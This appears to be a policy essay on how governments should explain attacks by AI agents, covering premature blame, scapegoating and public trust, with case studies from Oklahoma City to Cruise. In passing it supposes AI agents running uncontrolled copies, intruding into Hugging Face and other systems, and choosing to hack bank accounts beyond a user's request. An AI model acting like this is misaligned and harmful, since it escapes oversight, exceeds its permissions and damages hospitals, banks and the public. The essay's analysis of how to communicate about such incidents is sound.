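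An official can be blunt about an AI agent and still leave people with something to do, by asking them to prepare for the effects of the attack instead of trying to stop the agent. If investigators had established the facts, a spokesperson might say: "Nobody can shut this agent down from one place, because copies are running on computers we don't control. Network companies are blocking it, and most of the systems it has tried to break into have kept it out. You don't need to do anything about the agent itself. If your power goes off, it will probably be off for hours, not days. Charge your phone now, and if you depend on medical equipment at home, call the number on the screen."

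This adaptation drops the false claim that each listener can help defeat the attack and keeps the claim that each listener can reduce the harm to their own household. The evidence for the adaptation is indirect, because most of the experiments behind Witte's model concern threats that a person can prevent on their own, such as lung cancer.

### Whether to mention the worst case

Some officials may prefer never to mention an AI beyond anyone's control, in case doing so draws attention away from everything else. AI critics have similarly objected that talk of human extinction distracts from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

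In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In all three experiments, people were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

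So a minister who acknowledges that nobody may be in charge of an agent probably won't make people forget that their bank is offline. The experiments don't address fatalism, because Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried people were, not whether they thought anything could be done. Someone can be very worried about both a rogue AI and a frozen bank account and do nothing about either. The participants were also reading headlines on an ordinary day, not deciding what to do in an emergency, such as whether to store water before the supply stopped.

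## What happened when governments blamed too early

Frightened people want to know who is to blame, and officials and journalists feel pressure to tell them. The first public explanations of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the 2001 anthrax letters and the 2004 Madrid train bombings were all wrong. Such mistakes can lead to scapegoating, which means blaming a person, group or thing without adequate evidence, often to relieve others of blame.

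### Oklahoma City: careful officials, careless sources

On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb at a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, 19 of them children. The government accused nobody on the record. That afternoon the attorney general, Janet Reno, told reporters she could not say how long it would take to be certain who was responsible, and she would not yet call the bombing terrorism, according to Federal News Service's *Statement by President Bill Clinton and Briefing by Attorney General Janet Reno* (1995). The next day President Clinton asked Americans not to jump to conclusions or stereotype anybody.

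Anonymous officials were less careful. One told CBS that the attack had "Middle Eastern terrorism written all over it", and the newsreader Connie Chung repeated this on air. Police put out a bulletin for two men of "Middle Eastern appearance". Fuchs's *Jumping to Conclusions in Oklahoma City* recounts how one federal official later defended the suspicion on three grounds. The bomb resembled those of Islamic terrorists, radicals had threatened revenge for a recent arrest, and some had gathered in the city before. These were good reasons to investigate, but only the first had anything to do with the bomb itself. The date suggested a different kind of suspect, because it was the second anniversary of the deadly end of a federal siege near Waco, Texas, which had enraged Americans who hated the government. Most news organisations mentioned the anniversary only far down in their stories.

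By Thursday afternoon the FBI had sketches of two white men who had rented the truck used in the Oklahoma City bombing. Its commander there, Weldon Kennedy, announced warrants for them and denied that the bureau had any suspect in custody. Meanwhile, innocent men of Middle Eastern origin were being linked to the attack. *Two wanted in Oklahoma City bombing* (Canfield, 1995) reports that CNN was naming them and that a law enforcement source in New York told the Associated Press that one of them, a taxi driver, was a suspect.

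Ibrahim Ahmad, an American citizen who lived four miles from the building, had flown out that morning to see his family in Jordan. QOSHE's *In 1995, a Heinous Crime Led to Another Dark Episode in America*, a repost of a Slate article, describes what followed. Agents questioned Ahmad in Chicago for hours, apologised and rebooked him through London, where officers strip-searched him before the FBI flew him back in handcuffs. Reporters described silicone in his luggage as possible bomb material, though it was for his father's leaking sink. CBS and CNN showed his luggage label with his address and telephone number. Camera crews and angry strangers came to the house, and his wife fled with their two small daughters. The friend who sheltered them began to suspect him too.

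On Friday the FBI arrested Timothy McVeigh, a white army veteran whom police had stopped for a traffic offence within 90 minutes of the explosion. The Washington Post reported Ahmad's release in the last of 36 paragraphs.

The Council on American-Islamic Relations, an advocacy group, recorded 222 incidents of harassment and violence against Muslims after the bombing. That total doesn't show how many would have happened anyway, but there is little doubt about the motive in some cases. In Texas a man shouted "Here's a bomb for you lady" at a day-care teacher and threw a sack of cans. In Oklahoma City, attackers shouting anti-Muslim insults broke the windows of a pregnant Iraqi refugee, Suhair Al Mosawi, who then lost her baby. SPLC's *Remembering Oklahoma* (2015) criticises the television pundit Steven Emerson, who had called the wish for mass casualties "a Middle Eastern trait", but says he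 was not directly responsible for her loss. Nobody can trace her attackers to a particular broadcast. Some people needed very little prompting, since a Muslim organisation in Los Angeles received a threat within hours of the bombing.

### The anthrax letters: false reassurance, then a false suspect

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, US health secretary Tommy Thompson announced that a man in Florida had anthrax, a bacterial disease that is often fatal when people inhale the spores. He first said that "based on what we know at this point" it appeared to be an isolated case. Within minutes he dropped the caveat, saying "This is an isolated case" and "There's no evidence of terrorism" (CNN, *HHS Secretary Holds News Briefing on Florida Anthrax Case*, 2001). He also mentioned that the patient had drunk from a stream in North Carolina.

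Someone had posted anthrax to news organisations more than two weeks earlier. The patient, photo editor Robert Stevens, died the next day. Several people in New York already had skin infections that their doctors had not recognised as anthrax. The sender posted two more letters, to senators, between 6 and 9 October. In all, 22 people fell ill and five of them died, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010).

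On 4 October investigators had barely begun to look, so "no evidence" meant little. Thompson could cite only two earlier American cases, from 1974 and from the previous year, and the patient appeared to have the inhaled form. CDC's *Public Health Message Regarding Anthrax Case* (2001), from the same day, was more careful, keeping the words "so far" and warning that more reports might follow. Thompson had to abandon his reassurance within days, though it is hard to show that it caused any deaths, because health officials were already alerting doctors and tracing where Stevens had been.

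Ten months later the government made the opposite mistake. On 6 August 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, said on breakfast television that Steven Hatfill, a scientist, was "a person of interest", and he repeated it at a news conference on 22 August. Hatfill had worked at an army laboratory that held the same strain of anthrax, and several people had reported him to the FBI. He had also been taking an antibiotic used against the disease, but he had a persistent infection that explained this. The evidence was circumstantial, and many other scientists had access to the strain.

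Senator Chuck Grassley pointed out in a letter to Ashcroft that the Justice Department's long-standing policy was to name only people it had charged, wanted for questioning or was seeking under a warrant. Grassley understood that Louisiana State University had fired Hatfill after one of the department's offices told it to stop using him on courses the office funded. The department later admitted that "person of interest" had no formal definition. It claimed to have used the phrase to deflect attention from Hatfill, CBS News reported, though few viewers would have taken it that way. Hatfill said that a "person of interest" appears when officials face "intense political pressure" over a crime they have failed to solve (CNN, 2002).

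In spring 2006 the FBI eliminated Steven Hatfill as a suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, but it did not clear him publicly until August 2008, according to emptywheel's *FBI's Robert Mueller Still Engaging in an Anthrax Cover Up* (2009), a blog post that quotes Senator Grassley's questions to the bureau. In June 2008 the government had agreed to pay Hatfill $2.825 million and buy him an annuity of $150,000 a year, while denying liability.

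The department then concluded that another army scientist, Bruce Ivins, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) found the genetic evidence consistent with the FBI's account, but not enough by itself to establish where the spores came from. The reviewers also wanted the public to hear about the limits of this kind of science.

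### Madrid: "no doubt" three days before an election

On Thursday 11 March 2004, ten bombs exploded on four commuter trains in Madrid and killed 191 people. Spaniards were due to vote that Sunday. According to a US embassy cable that the news site Scoop published, the interior minister, Ángel Acebes, said the government had "no doubt" that ETA was responsible. ETA was a Basque separatist group that had killed more than 800 people over the previous decades.

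It was reasonable to suspect ETA at first. Police had foiled an ETA plot to bomb a train in Madrid at Christmas, and less than two weeks before the bombings they had stopped a van carrying half a tonne of explosives toward the capital. Asia Times' *Spain's 3/11* (2004) reports that the leader of the opposition and the Basque premier blamed ETA too. These facts showed what ETA was capable of, but they didn't establish who had bombed the trains.

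Spain then got other countries to endorse its claim. That day the UN Security Council met for five minutes and unanimously condemned the attacks "perpetrated by the terrorist group ETA". Some members hesitated but took Spain's word, according to Leopold (2004). By evening Spanish police had found a van with detonators and a tape of Koranic verses. Acebes disclosed the find, but ETA remained his main suspect. On Saturday, police arrested five men from Morocco and India, and crowds outside the governing party's offices accused it of lying. The Socialists won Sunday's election by about five points.

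Spain's ambassador later told the Security Council that his government had been "firmly convinced" of ETA's guilt. That may well have been true on Thursday morning, but it doesn't explain why ministers kept presenting ETA as the main suspect for two more days, when Islamist responsibility would have reminded voters of the unpopular war in Iraq. *Fear or Falsehood* (Olmeda, 2005) concludes that Prime Minister José María Aznar lost control of the story because he lacked credibility.

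It is uncertain whether the false claim decided the election. Party polls leaked the night before the bombings had shown a dead heat, according to a magazine article on Canal UGR, a University of Granada site. The economist José García Montalvo later compared the ballots of Spaniards abroad, who had voted before the attack, with those of residents, and concluded that the government would have won without the bombings. But his method measures the combined effect of everything that influenced voters between Thursday and Sunday, including the shock, the war and the official account, so it can't isolate the effect of blaming ETA.

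At least one person died in a quarrel over the accusation. On Saturday in Pamplona, a police officer and his son killed the officer's neighbour Ángel Berrueta, a baker who had refused to display a poster against ETA. The theory that ETA was involved also persisted without evidence. A Spanish court found no proof of it in 2007, but openDemocracy described how a conspiracy account had spread "huge uncertainty and doubt".

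### What happens to people who resemble the culprit

A correct accusation can still harm innocent people. The US government was right that al-Qaeda carried out the September 11 attacks, but the FBI recorded 481 anti-Muslim hate crimes in 2001, up from 28 the year before. One early victim of the backlash was Balbir Singh Sodhi, a Sikh petrol station owner in Arizona whose killer mistook him for a Muslim.

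Police missed many hate crimes in both years and may have looked harder in 2001, but that could hardly explain a seventeenfold rise. Emma Hanes and Stephen Machin found in police records that hate crimes against Asians and Arabs rose in England almost immediately after September 11, though England had not been attacked. News of an attack seems to be enough to cause a rise. In the United States the surge subsided within a week or so. President Bush visited a mosque in Washington on 17 September and said "Islam is peace", but the dates alone aren't enough to tell whether this helped or the anger was simply fading.

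Better evidence about official wording comes from the pandemic. On 16 March 2020 President Trump first called the coronavirus "the Chinese Virus" on Twitter. Yulin Hswen and colleagues examined nearly 1.3 million hashtags from the two weeks around that tweet. About 50% of the hashtags used with #chinesevirus were hostile to Asians, compared with 20% of those used with #covid19. People who already disliked Asians probably preferred #chinesevirus, so this comparison doesn't show that the label made anyone hostile.

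Two other studies come closer to showing cause. Andy Cao, Jason Lindo and Jiee Zhong found that reported anti-Asian incidents jumped after Trump's tweets, and jumped more in counties that had voted for him in 2016. Fear of the virus alone would not obviously explain that pattern, though those counties may have differed in other ways. In an experiment by Lindsay Dhanani and Berkeley Franz, Americans who read a description of COVID-19 that stressed its link to China reported more negative attitudes toward Asian Americans than those who read a neutral version. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the wording caused the difference. But they measured attitudes, and few people with a slightly worse attitude go on to attack anyone. An official's choice of label can make people more hostile, but nobody has measured how many assaults follow.

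### Who could take the blame for an AI attack

There appears to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of people attacking or harassing a group because they suspected an AI attack. Smaller incidents and older precedents suggest who would be at risk.

A foreign state is the obvious first suspect. In November 2025 Anthropic announced with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI model Claude to break into organisations. Outside security researchers complained that it had published too little technical evidence to check the claim. The finding may be right, and Anthropic accused only a hacking group. After an attack that killed people, fewer listeners would distinguish between such a group and Chinese people in general, and many AI researchers in the United States were born in China. Under a programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022,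 the US Justice Department arrested the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021 and dropped the charges a year later. In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers. Those who felt unsafe may have been more likely to answer, but a few cases like Chen's would be enough to make scientists reluctant to help an investigation.

One company can also be blamed for another's conduct. The photo caption about the British institute's test attributed an Anthropic model's misbehavior to OpenAI.

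Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would struggle most to clear themselves because they have no records of what users do with the models. If OpenAI had kept quiet in July, people could have kept suspecting that Hugging Face's intruder was using an open model, and nobody could have disproved it.

Companies sometimes blame their own staff. In February 2025 users found that someone had told Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to ignore sources saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive attributed the change to an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not absorbed xAI's culture. Even if that was true, xAI had let one person make the change without review. Staff may also face danger from outside the company. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist, even though no AI had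 attacked anybody.

### When the machine takes the blame

The opposite error is to accuse no human at all. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues tested how people react to this in eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants read that either an employee or an algorithm had discriminated against women. They were less outraged when it was the algorithm, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers found that this was because people did not think an algorithm had a prejudiced motive.

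The result may not carry over fully to an attack, because motive is central to discrimination, whereas an attack that wipes out a hospital's records does harm whatever anyone intended. Carro and Lagnado's experiment on hacked bank accounts suggests that some of it does carry over, because participants blamed the user less when the AI chose to hack. That was partly fair, since the user had asked the AI to do less than it did. It becomes a problem when a company or minister encourages people to treat the AI's choice as the only cause.

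People may also put too much blame on the human when a human and a machine share control. When Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes in which a human driver and an automated car both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because, like the part of a car that absorbs an impact, they absorb the blame for a system that others designed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Arizona. Federal investigators faulted the safety driver, who had been watching a video on her phone, and Uber's weak safety culture. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

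So blame can fall on the machine or the most junior human instead of the people who chose the safeguards. But most people in the YouGov poll on the 2026 intrusions blamed the company. Officials can keep attention on the company by saying at the same time what the agent did and who was running it.

### Whether silence protects the powerful

Campaigners and victims can reply that waiting to name anyone helps negligent companies. A government that regulates a developer, buys from it or wants its investment has its own reasons to keep waiting. The delay over the Medicare portal supports this complaint, because there was no innocent party to protect once OpenAI had recognised its own agent. Silence also allows rumours to spread, and people may blame whoever they already dislike.

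This is a strong objection to waiting for certainty, but it has less force against waiting for evidence. It also makes no distinction between naming a company and naming a person. A large developer has lawyers and press officers, and can answer an accusation the same day with its own records. Two days passed before Ahmad learned, in an airport, what the networks had said about him. Officials can repair much of the damage to a company wrongly linked to an attack by correcting the mistake promptly, but Hatfill waited six years for a correction. So there is a case for naming a company earlier than a person, provided officials describe its role ("the agent was running on this company's account") and leave guilt to a court.

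Officials who withhold a name should also tell the public when they will say more, and have someone outside the investigation check that their reason for withholding it still holds. Hatfill's case shows why the check has to cover people the government has already named. The FBI took two years to clear him publicly after ruling him out, though it had no operational need that outweighed clearing him.

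### A rule for naming

The more harm that naming a suspect could do, and the harder that harm would be to undo, the stronger the evidence should be. Past behaviour can justify investigating a suspect, but officials need evidence from the attack itself before naming that suspect.

| What officials want to say | What they should have first |
|---|---|
| "An AI agent did this" | Traces in the victim's logs that ordinary attack tools rarely leave, and a second team that agrees |
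| "Nobody directed it" | The agent's instructions, or equally direct evidence of its task |
| "It was a fault" or "it was natural" | The fault itself, or a search that would probably have found an attack |
| A company's system took part | The company's admission, or a precise match between its records and the victim's logs |
| A particular person did it | A criminal charge, or a warrant and a need for the public's help |
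| A state or armed group did it | Two independent kinds of evidence from this attack, and a stated level of confidence |
| A nationality, religion or profession is suspect | Nothing is enough |

The one exception is when people need a name to protect themselves, for example because a particular company's AI agent is still moving money. Officials should then give the name sooner and say how weak the evidence is. The rule also has to cover anonymous briefings, or officials will pass their guesses to reporters.

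After the Oklahoma City bombing, Reno, Clinton and Kennedy kept to something like this rule, but that did not protect Ahmad. Kennedy could properly publish the sketches because the FBI had tied the two men to the truck and believed they were armed. The leaks would have broken the rule, but a government can't stop every leak or control what CNN reports. But the US government could have answered faster and more specifically. Once the agents in Chicago had let Ahmad go, a spokesperson asked about him could have said: "We questioned a traveller because of where and when he flew. He is not a suspect. Please don't publish his name."

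In the anthrax case, the rule would have required Thompson to keep the health agency's qualifier, "so far". Ashcroft could not have named Hatfill, who had not been charged and had no warrant out for his arrest. Hatfill was giving press conferences, so the government did not need the public's help to find him. Ivins is a harder case, because he was dead and could not be charged, but people wanted to know whether the killer was still free. Prosecutors could have published their evidence and said plainly that no court had tested it.

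In Madrid, Acebes would have had to hold back for a few hours at most. On Thursday morning he could have said, "ETA planned to bomb a train in December, so we are looking at ETA first. We have no evidence from these trains yet." That evening he could have mentioned the van and the tape and said the question was open. Spain's diplomats would have asked the Security Council to condemn the bombings without naming who was responsible.

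## What a statement does to later trust in AI and in safety claims

When officials get the cause of an attack wrong, people have less reason to believe their next statement, including a claim that an AI system is safe enough to use. Most people cannot test such safety claims, whether they come from a government or a developer, so they judge them partly by whether the speaker has been right before.

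Suppose eleven hospitals lose their records in an attack, and a minister says that day that AI was not involved. Three weeks later, a developer discovers that its agent was responsible. Patients now have a reason to trust both the minister and the developer less. Some may also lose confidence in the AI that reads X-rays at the same hospitals, though it had no part in the attack.

### Whose trust changes

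*Conditional Values* (2026), a paper on attitudes to AI, argues that people judge separately whether to trust an AI system's competence, technology companies, regulators and scientists. These judgments can even move in opposite directions. The paper cites research by Molina and Sundar in which distrust of humans sometimes made people trust AI more.

Distrust can also spread from a government to the AI it uses. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, describes a Thai study in which trust in the government's AI depended largely on trust in the government. If that holds elsewhere, a minister's mistaken statement about the hospitals could make people warier of the tax office's chatbot.

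A reasonable listener would revise each judgment according to what the news shows about it. Nobody has measured whether people do this after an AI incident, but the table gives a standard to compare their reactions against.

| What people later learn | Trust in officials | Trust in the developer | Trust in other companies' AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials ruled out AI before anyone had checked | Much lower | Unchanged | Unchanged |
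| The developer hid its agent's role | Slightly lower, if officials had repeated its denial as fact | Much lower | Slightly lower, since others could do the same |
| Agents from several developers have done the same thing | Unchanged | Lower | Much lower |

### Why trust falls faster than it rises

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He had asked 103 students how much each of 45 invented news events would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad news, such as falsified safety records, changed their trust much more than good news, such as a year without safety problems.

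Slovic gave several reasons. Bad events are visible and specific, whereas good management mostly means that nothing happens. People give bad news more weight and consider its sources more credible. People who distrust the managers also avoid the contact that might change their minds.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. In the two surveys behind *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), however, people's reactions to news depended both on whether it was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the nuclear industry or the food supply. An intrusion that confirms a critic's suspicions may do little to change the mind of someone who already trusts the developer.

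The asymmetry may also come partly from sound reasoning. A careless plant will often get through a year without an accident, so a clean year is much weaker evidence about the managers than falsified records are.

A wrong statement can lower trust in an agency much more than a correct one raises it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a careful agency's firm statements turn out wrong 1% of the time and a careless agency's 20% of the time, and that a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that a particular agency is careful. By Bayes' rule, one correct statement raises that figure to 83%, while one wrong statement lowers it to 17%. After the wrong statement, the agency would need about 14 correct statements in a row to return to 80%.

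Trust falls less if the agency admitted that it might be wrong. Suppose it had said there was "about a nine in ten chance" that criminals were responsible. A careful agency will be wrong about 10% of the time when it says this, and a careless one perhaps 30% of the time. If the statement turns out to be wrong, the listener's 80% confidence that the agency is careful falls only to 57%.

### When later evidence contradicts a confident statement

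In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues tested a version of this with 328 British adults in November 2020. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other heard that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then read that the most reliable research now put the figure nearer 40%.

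The two groups started out equally trusting and equally willing to be vaccinated, although the researchers had expected the confident announcement to do better at first. The new finding lowered trust in both groups, but more among those who had heard the confident version. Afterwards the gap in trust was 0.34 standard deviations, so about 63% of the people who had heard the range trusted the representative more than the average person in the other group did. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further in the confident group.

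The range helped even though 40% fell outside it. But one announcement also promised that the government would be able to lift restrictions, while the other said only that it might, so some of the lost trust could have come from the broken promise.

In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns ran a cleaner test on 2,165 British adults that December. Everyone assigned the same topic saw the same estimate, and some also saw a range around it. A later update put the true figure at the bad end of the range. Adding the range had almost no negative effect at first. After the update, people who had seen a range for the vaccine's effectiveness were more willing to take it than those who had seen only the single figure, and they were more likely to say that the update was what they had expected.

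The benefit was weaker when the estimate concerned side effects, and could be due to chance. This calls for caution here because claims about AI are usually about safety. Stedtnitz and colleagues also measured views of the vaccine, not trust in the person who announced it. Both experiments took place in one sitting, while the same process takes weeks or months in a real crisis.

People may also lose trust in a speaker without rejecting what the speaker described. Batteux and colleagues cite a study of investment forecasts that proved wrong. Investors lost trust in forecasters who had not admitted any uncertainty, but they kept their money in the investment. In the vaccine experiment, however, trust in the representative and willingness to be vaccinated fell by similar amounts.

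### What candour costs now

Earlier experiments showed that being open about uncertainty often reduces trust only slightly at the time, but being open about bad news can reduce it more. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, ran experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague reassurance about a hypothetical vaccine, such as that its side effects were "acceptable". Others read specific facts, which were unfavourable in some versions, such as that it was less safe than a flu vaccine.

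Telling people unfavourable facts about a vaccine made them less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Petersen argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that hesitation caused by openness is based on reasons, so officials can still answer it. It is harder to answer someone who suspects that officials are hiding something but doesn't know what.

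Transparency does not always have this drawback. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 British people in which transparent information did not lower their intention to be vaccinated. In a 2021 trial that the Harvard School of Public Health summarises, British adults who were neutral or negative about the vaccines found a balanced account of the evidence slightly more trustworthy than a message meant to persuade them. A second study, on nuclear power, had similar results.

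The doubt officials express also has to match the evidence. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its text on vaccines and autism from saying there was no link to saying a link could not be ruled out. Researchers showed the old or the new text to nearly 3,000 Americans. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), the new text made people see vaccines as riskier and lowered their trust in the agency. The science had not become less certain, so the added doubt was misleading. An official who keeps saying that an AI attack "cannot be ruled out" after engineers have traced the problem to a broken router would make the same mistake.

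Suppose a health service uses an AI to read X-rays, and an agent from the same developer has just broken into hospitals abroad. A minister could say, "The AI in our hospitals is safe." A more candid minister could say, "The X-ray system was not involved. In last year's checks it missed slightly fewer cancers than our doctors did. Nobody has yet tested how well it resists tampering. We expect the results of that test in March." Some patients would then ask for a doctor to read their X-ray, and waiting times might grow. But if the March test finds a weakness, the candid minister can announce it without contradicting the earlier statement, and patients have reason to believe the next assurance.

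Straight after an AI incident, a government may not yet know whether people should keep using the system, so it shouldn't count every drop in use as a failure of communication. By contrast, governments wanted people to take COVID-19 vaccines because trials had shown large benefits. Losing patients' confidence in an AI X-ray system for a few months does harm if the system is good, but if it isn't, the patients who avoided it were right.

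### British beef

British ministers reassured the public about beef for years and then had to withdraw those reassurances. BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread among cattle through feed made from animal remains. In May 1990, when people worried that it could infect humans, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In late 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef. On 20 March 1996 Dorrell had to tell Parliament that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal human brain disease, variant CJD.

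The official inquiry reported in October 2000, when more than 80 people had died or were dying. The total in Britain has since reached 178. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that the government had not lied. The government believed the risk to people was remote and was preoccupied with preventing an "alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. It found that the public felt betrayed when the danger became known, and lost confidence in official statements about risk.

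So officials can lose trust by saying things they sincerely believe. Dorrell's phrase left no room for him to be wrong, although the government had already taken precautions, such as banning the most dangerous cattle offal from human food, that made sense only if there was some risk.

The reassurance also weakened those precautions. The government did not tell the people enforcing them that human lives might be at stake, and the inquiry found that the widespread belief that BSE was no threat to people affected how rigorously they did the work. Similarly, if an AI developer assures its staff that an agent is harmless, they may have less reason to check whether the test environment can contain it.

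Dorrell later said he had made a mistake (BBC News, *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE*, 2000). The inquiry warned that expert committees should not water down their risk assessments for fear of alarming the public, according to The Independent. In a Commons debate the following February, an MP said farmers and victims' families still felt "bitterly betrayed" that nobody who had been in office had apologised or explained (Hansard, 2001). Britain also set up a Food Standards Agency, separate from the agriculture ministry. The trade publication Just Food described the agency as giving the independent, straightforward advice that people had lacked during the crisis.

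People went back to eating beef over the following years, but that doesn't show that they believed ministers again, because the government had also tightened the controls on meat. Nobody can say how far trust fell either, because the finding about confidence is the judgment of a three-person committee, and voters had other reasons to distrust the government of 1996.

### Cruise's account of a crash

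On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash to the national road safety regulator on a video call the next morning but left out the dragging. They tried to show a video, but a technical fault kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon the company filed a written report that also left it out. Cruise gave the regulator a full copy of the video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in another report ten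 days after the crash.

Everything Cruise said about the first collision was true, and its car had not caused it. But Cruise left out the only part of the incident in which the software had made a dangerous decision by itself, which regulators needed to know about to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that staff had hoped the video would need no explanation and had concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first impact.

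On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Its order, published by the California Public Utilities Commission, cites both the manoeuvre and the company's failure to disclose it at a meeting on 3 October. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November. By January the Justice Department was investigating, Liedtke (2024) reported for the Associated Press. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and to three years of oversight. A month later GM (2024) stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and resources it would need. The false report probably contributed to that decision, but robotaxis were also very expensive, so GM might have closed the business anyway.

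The damage to trust seems to have been mostly limited to Cruise. Its rival Waymo kept driving in San Francisco and opened its service to everyone there in June 2024. In an annual survey of American drivers by the motoring organisation AAA, 68% said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in early 2023, and 66% said so in early 2024, three months after the crash. Fear was already high, and two annual polls can't isolate the effect of one crash, but they show no sign of a collapse in trust in self-driving cars in general.

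People could tell the two companies' taxis apart by the name on the door. After an intrusion by an AI agent, few people would know which other products use the same developer's models, so distrust might spread further.

### Confidence in government after a cyberattack

An attack can also reduce trust in a government before any official has made a claim. In September 2020 criminals disabled the computers of the university hospital in Düsseldorf. About three weeks later, Ryan Shandler and Miguel Alberto Gomez surveyed about 700 people in the surrounding German state. Their *Cyber Conflict and the Erosion of Trust*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that 83% said they had lost some trust and 32% said they had lost nearly all of it.

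The difference behind those figures is less dramatic than they sound. Nobody had surveyed the residents before the attack, so Shandler and Gomez compared those who knew about it with similar residents who did not. Those who knew were about 0.2 points less confident, on a six-point scale, that the government could prevent such attacks.

Residents who felt dread had less confidence in the government, while those who felt angry had more. Among people who knew the details of the attack, dread was lower and the loss of confidence was smaller, so Shandler and Gomez advise leaders to release more information. Their advice is plausible but unproven, because people who follow the news closely may be calmer to begin with. The finding about anger also suggests that a government could gain confidence it hasn't earned by giving people someone to be angry with, which would not make hospitals any safer.

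### Where trust stands in 2026

An American official who explains an AI attack today faces a sceptical public. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC, with USAFacts, polled 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. Thomson-DeVeaux and Sanders (2026), in *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues*, report that about six in ten had little or no trust in federal information about the environment, foreign affairs, elections, abortion or immigration. On education, the share rose from 37% in 2019 to 53%.

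Much of this mistrust depends on which party holds the presidency. In the poll, 60% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans had low trust in federal information about crime. Under President Biden, Republicans' mistrust rose and Democrats' fell. On vaccines, the parties differed little, and about six in ten of each had low trust. Trust in a warning about an AI agent could follow either pattern, so a federal agency can't assume that the president's supporters will believe it.

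Large surveys about AI itself are older. KPMG and the University of Melbourne published one in 2025 that covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, 70% thought regulation was necessary, and 43% thought existing laws were adequate. The same year, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country 55% did, while in the United States 44% did and 47% did not.

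No published survey appears to have asked the same people, or even the same questions, shortly before and after one of the 2026 incidents. The AP-NORC poll began eight days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face intrusion, but the results that Thomson-DeVeaux and Sanders report do not cover AI. A government could collect this evidence cheaply by asking the same three questions every month, about trust in official statements on AI, in AI companies' statements and in the AI products people use. After the next incident, pollsters could compare the new answers with the earlier ones and see which kind of trust had fallen.

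### When the promoter explains the failure

Many governments encourage hospitals, schools and companies to adopt AI. If an AI system then fails, the ministers who explain the failure may have to admit that their own advice was bad. British agriculture officials had a similar conflict of interest, because one ministry looked after both farmers and food safety. The BSE inquiry found that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers over consumers, but the public could not see that, so the conflict made the ministry harder to believe even where its officials had resisted it.

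American aviation had the same problem, because for decades the law required the Federal Aviation Administration both to regulate air travel and to promote it. In May 1996 a plane from the budget airline ValuJet crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Soon afterwards the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, said that he had flown with ValuJet and that it was safe. In June the agency grounded the airline over safety failings. Later that year Congress took promotion out of the agency's safety mission.

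This conflict is more serious when a developer supplies both the evidence about an incident and the claim that its products are safe, as OpenAI did in its report on the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's assurance about the guardrails on its public products may well be true, and an outsider could check it by running the same guardrails over the raw records. Until someone does, a minister who tells the public that ChatGPT is unaffected is using the government's credibility to support a company's claim about itself.

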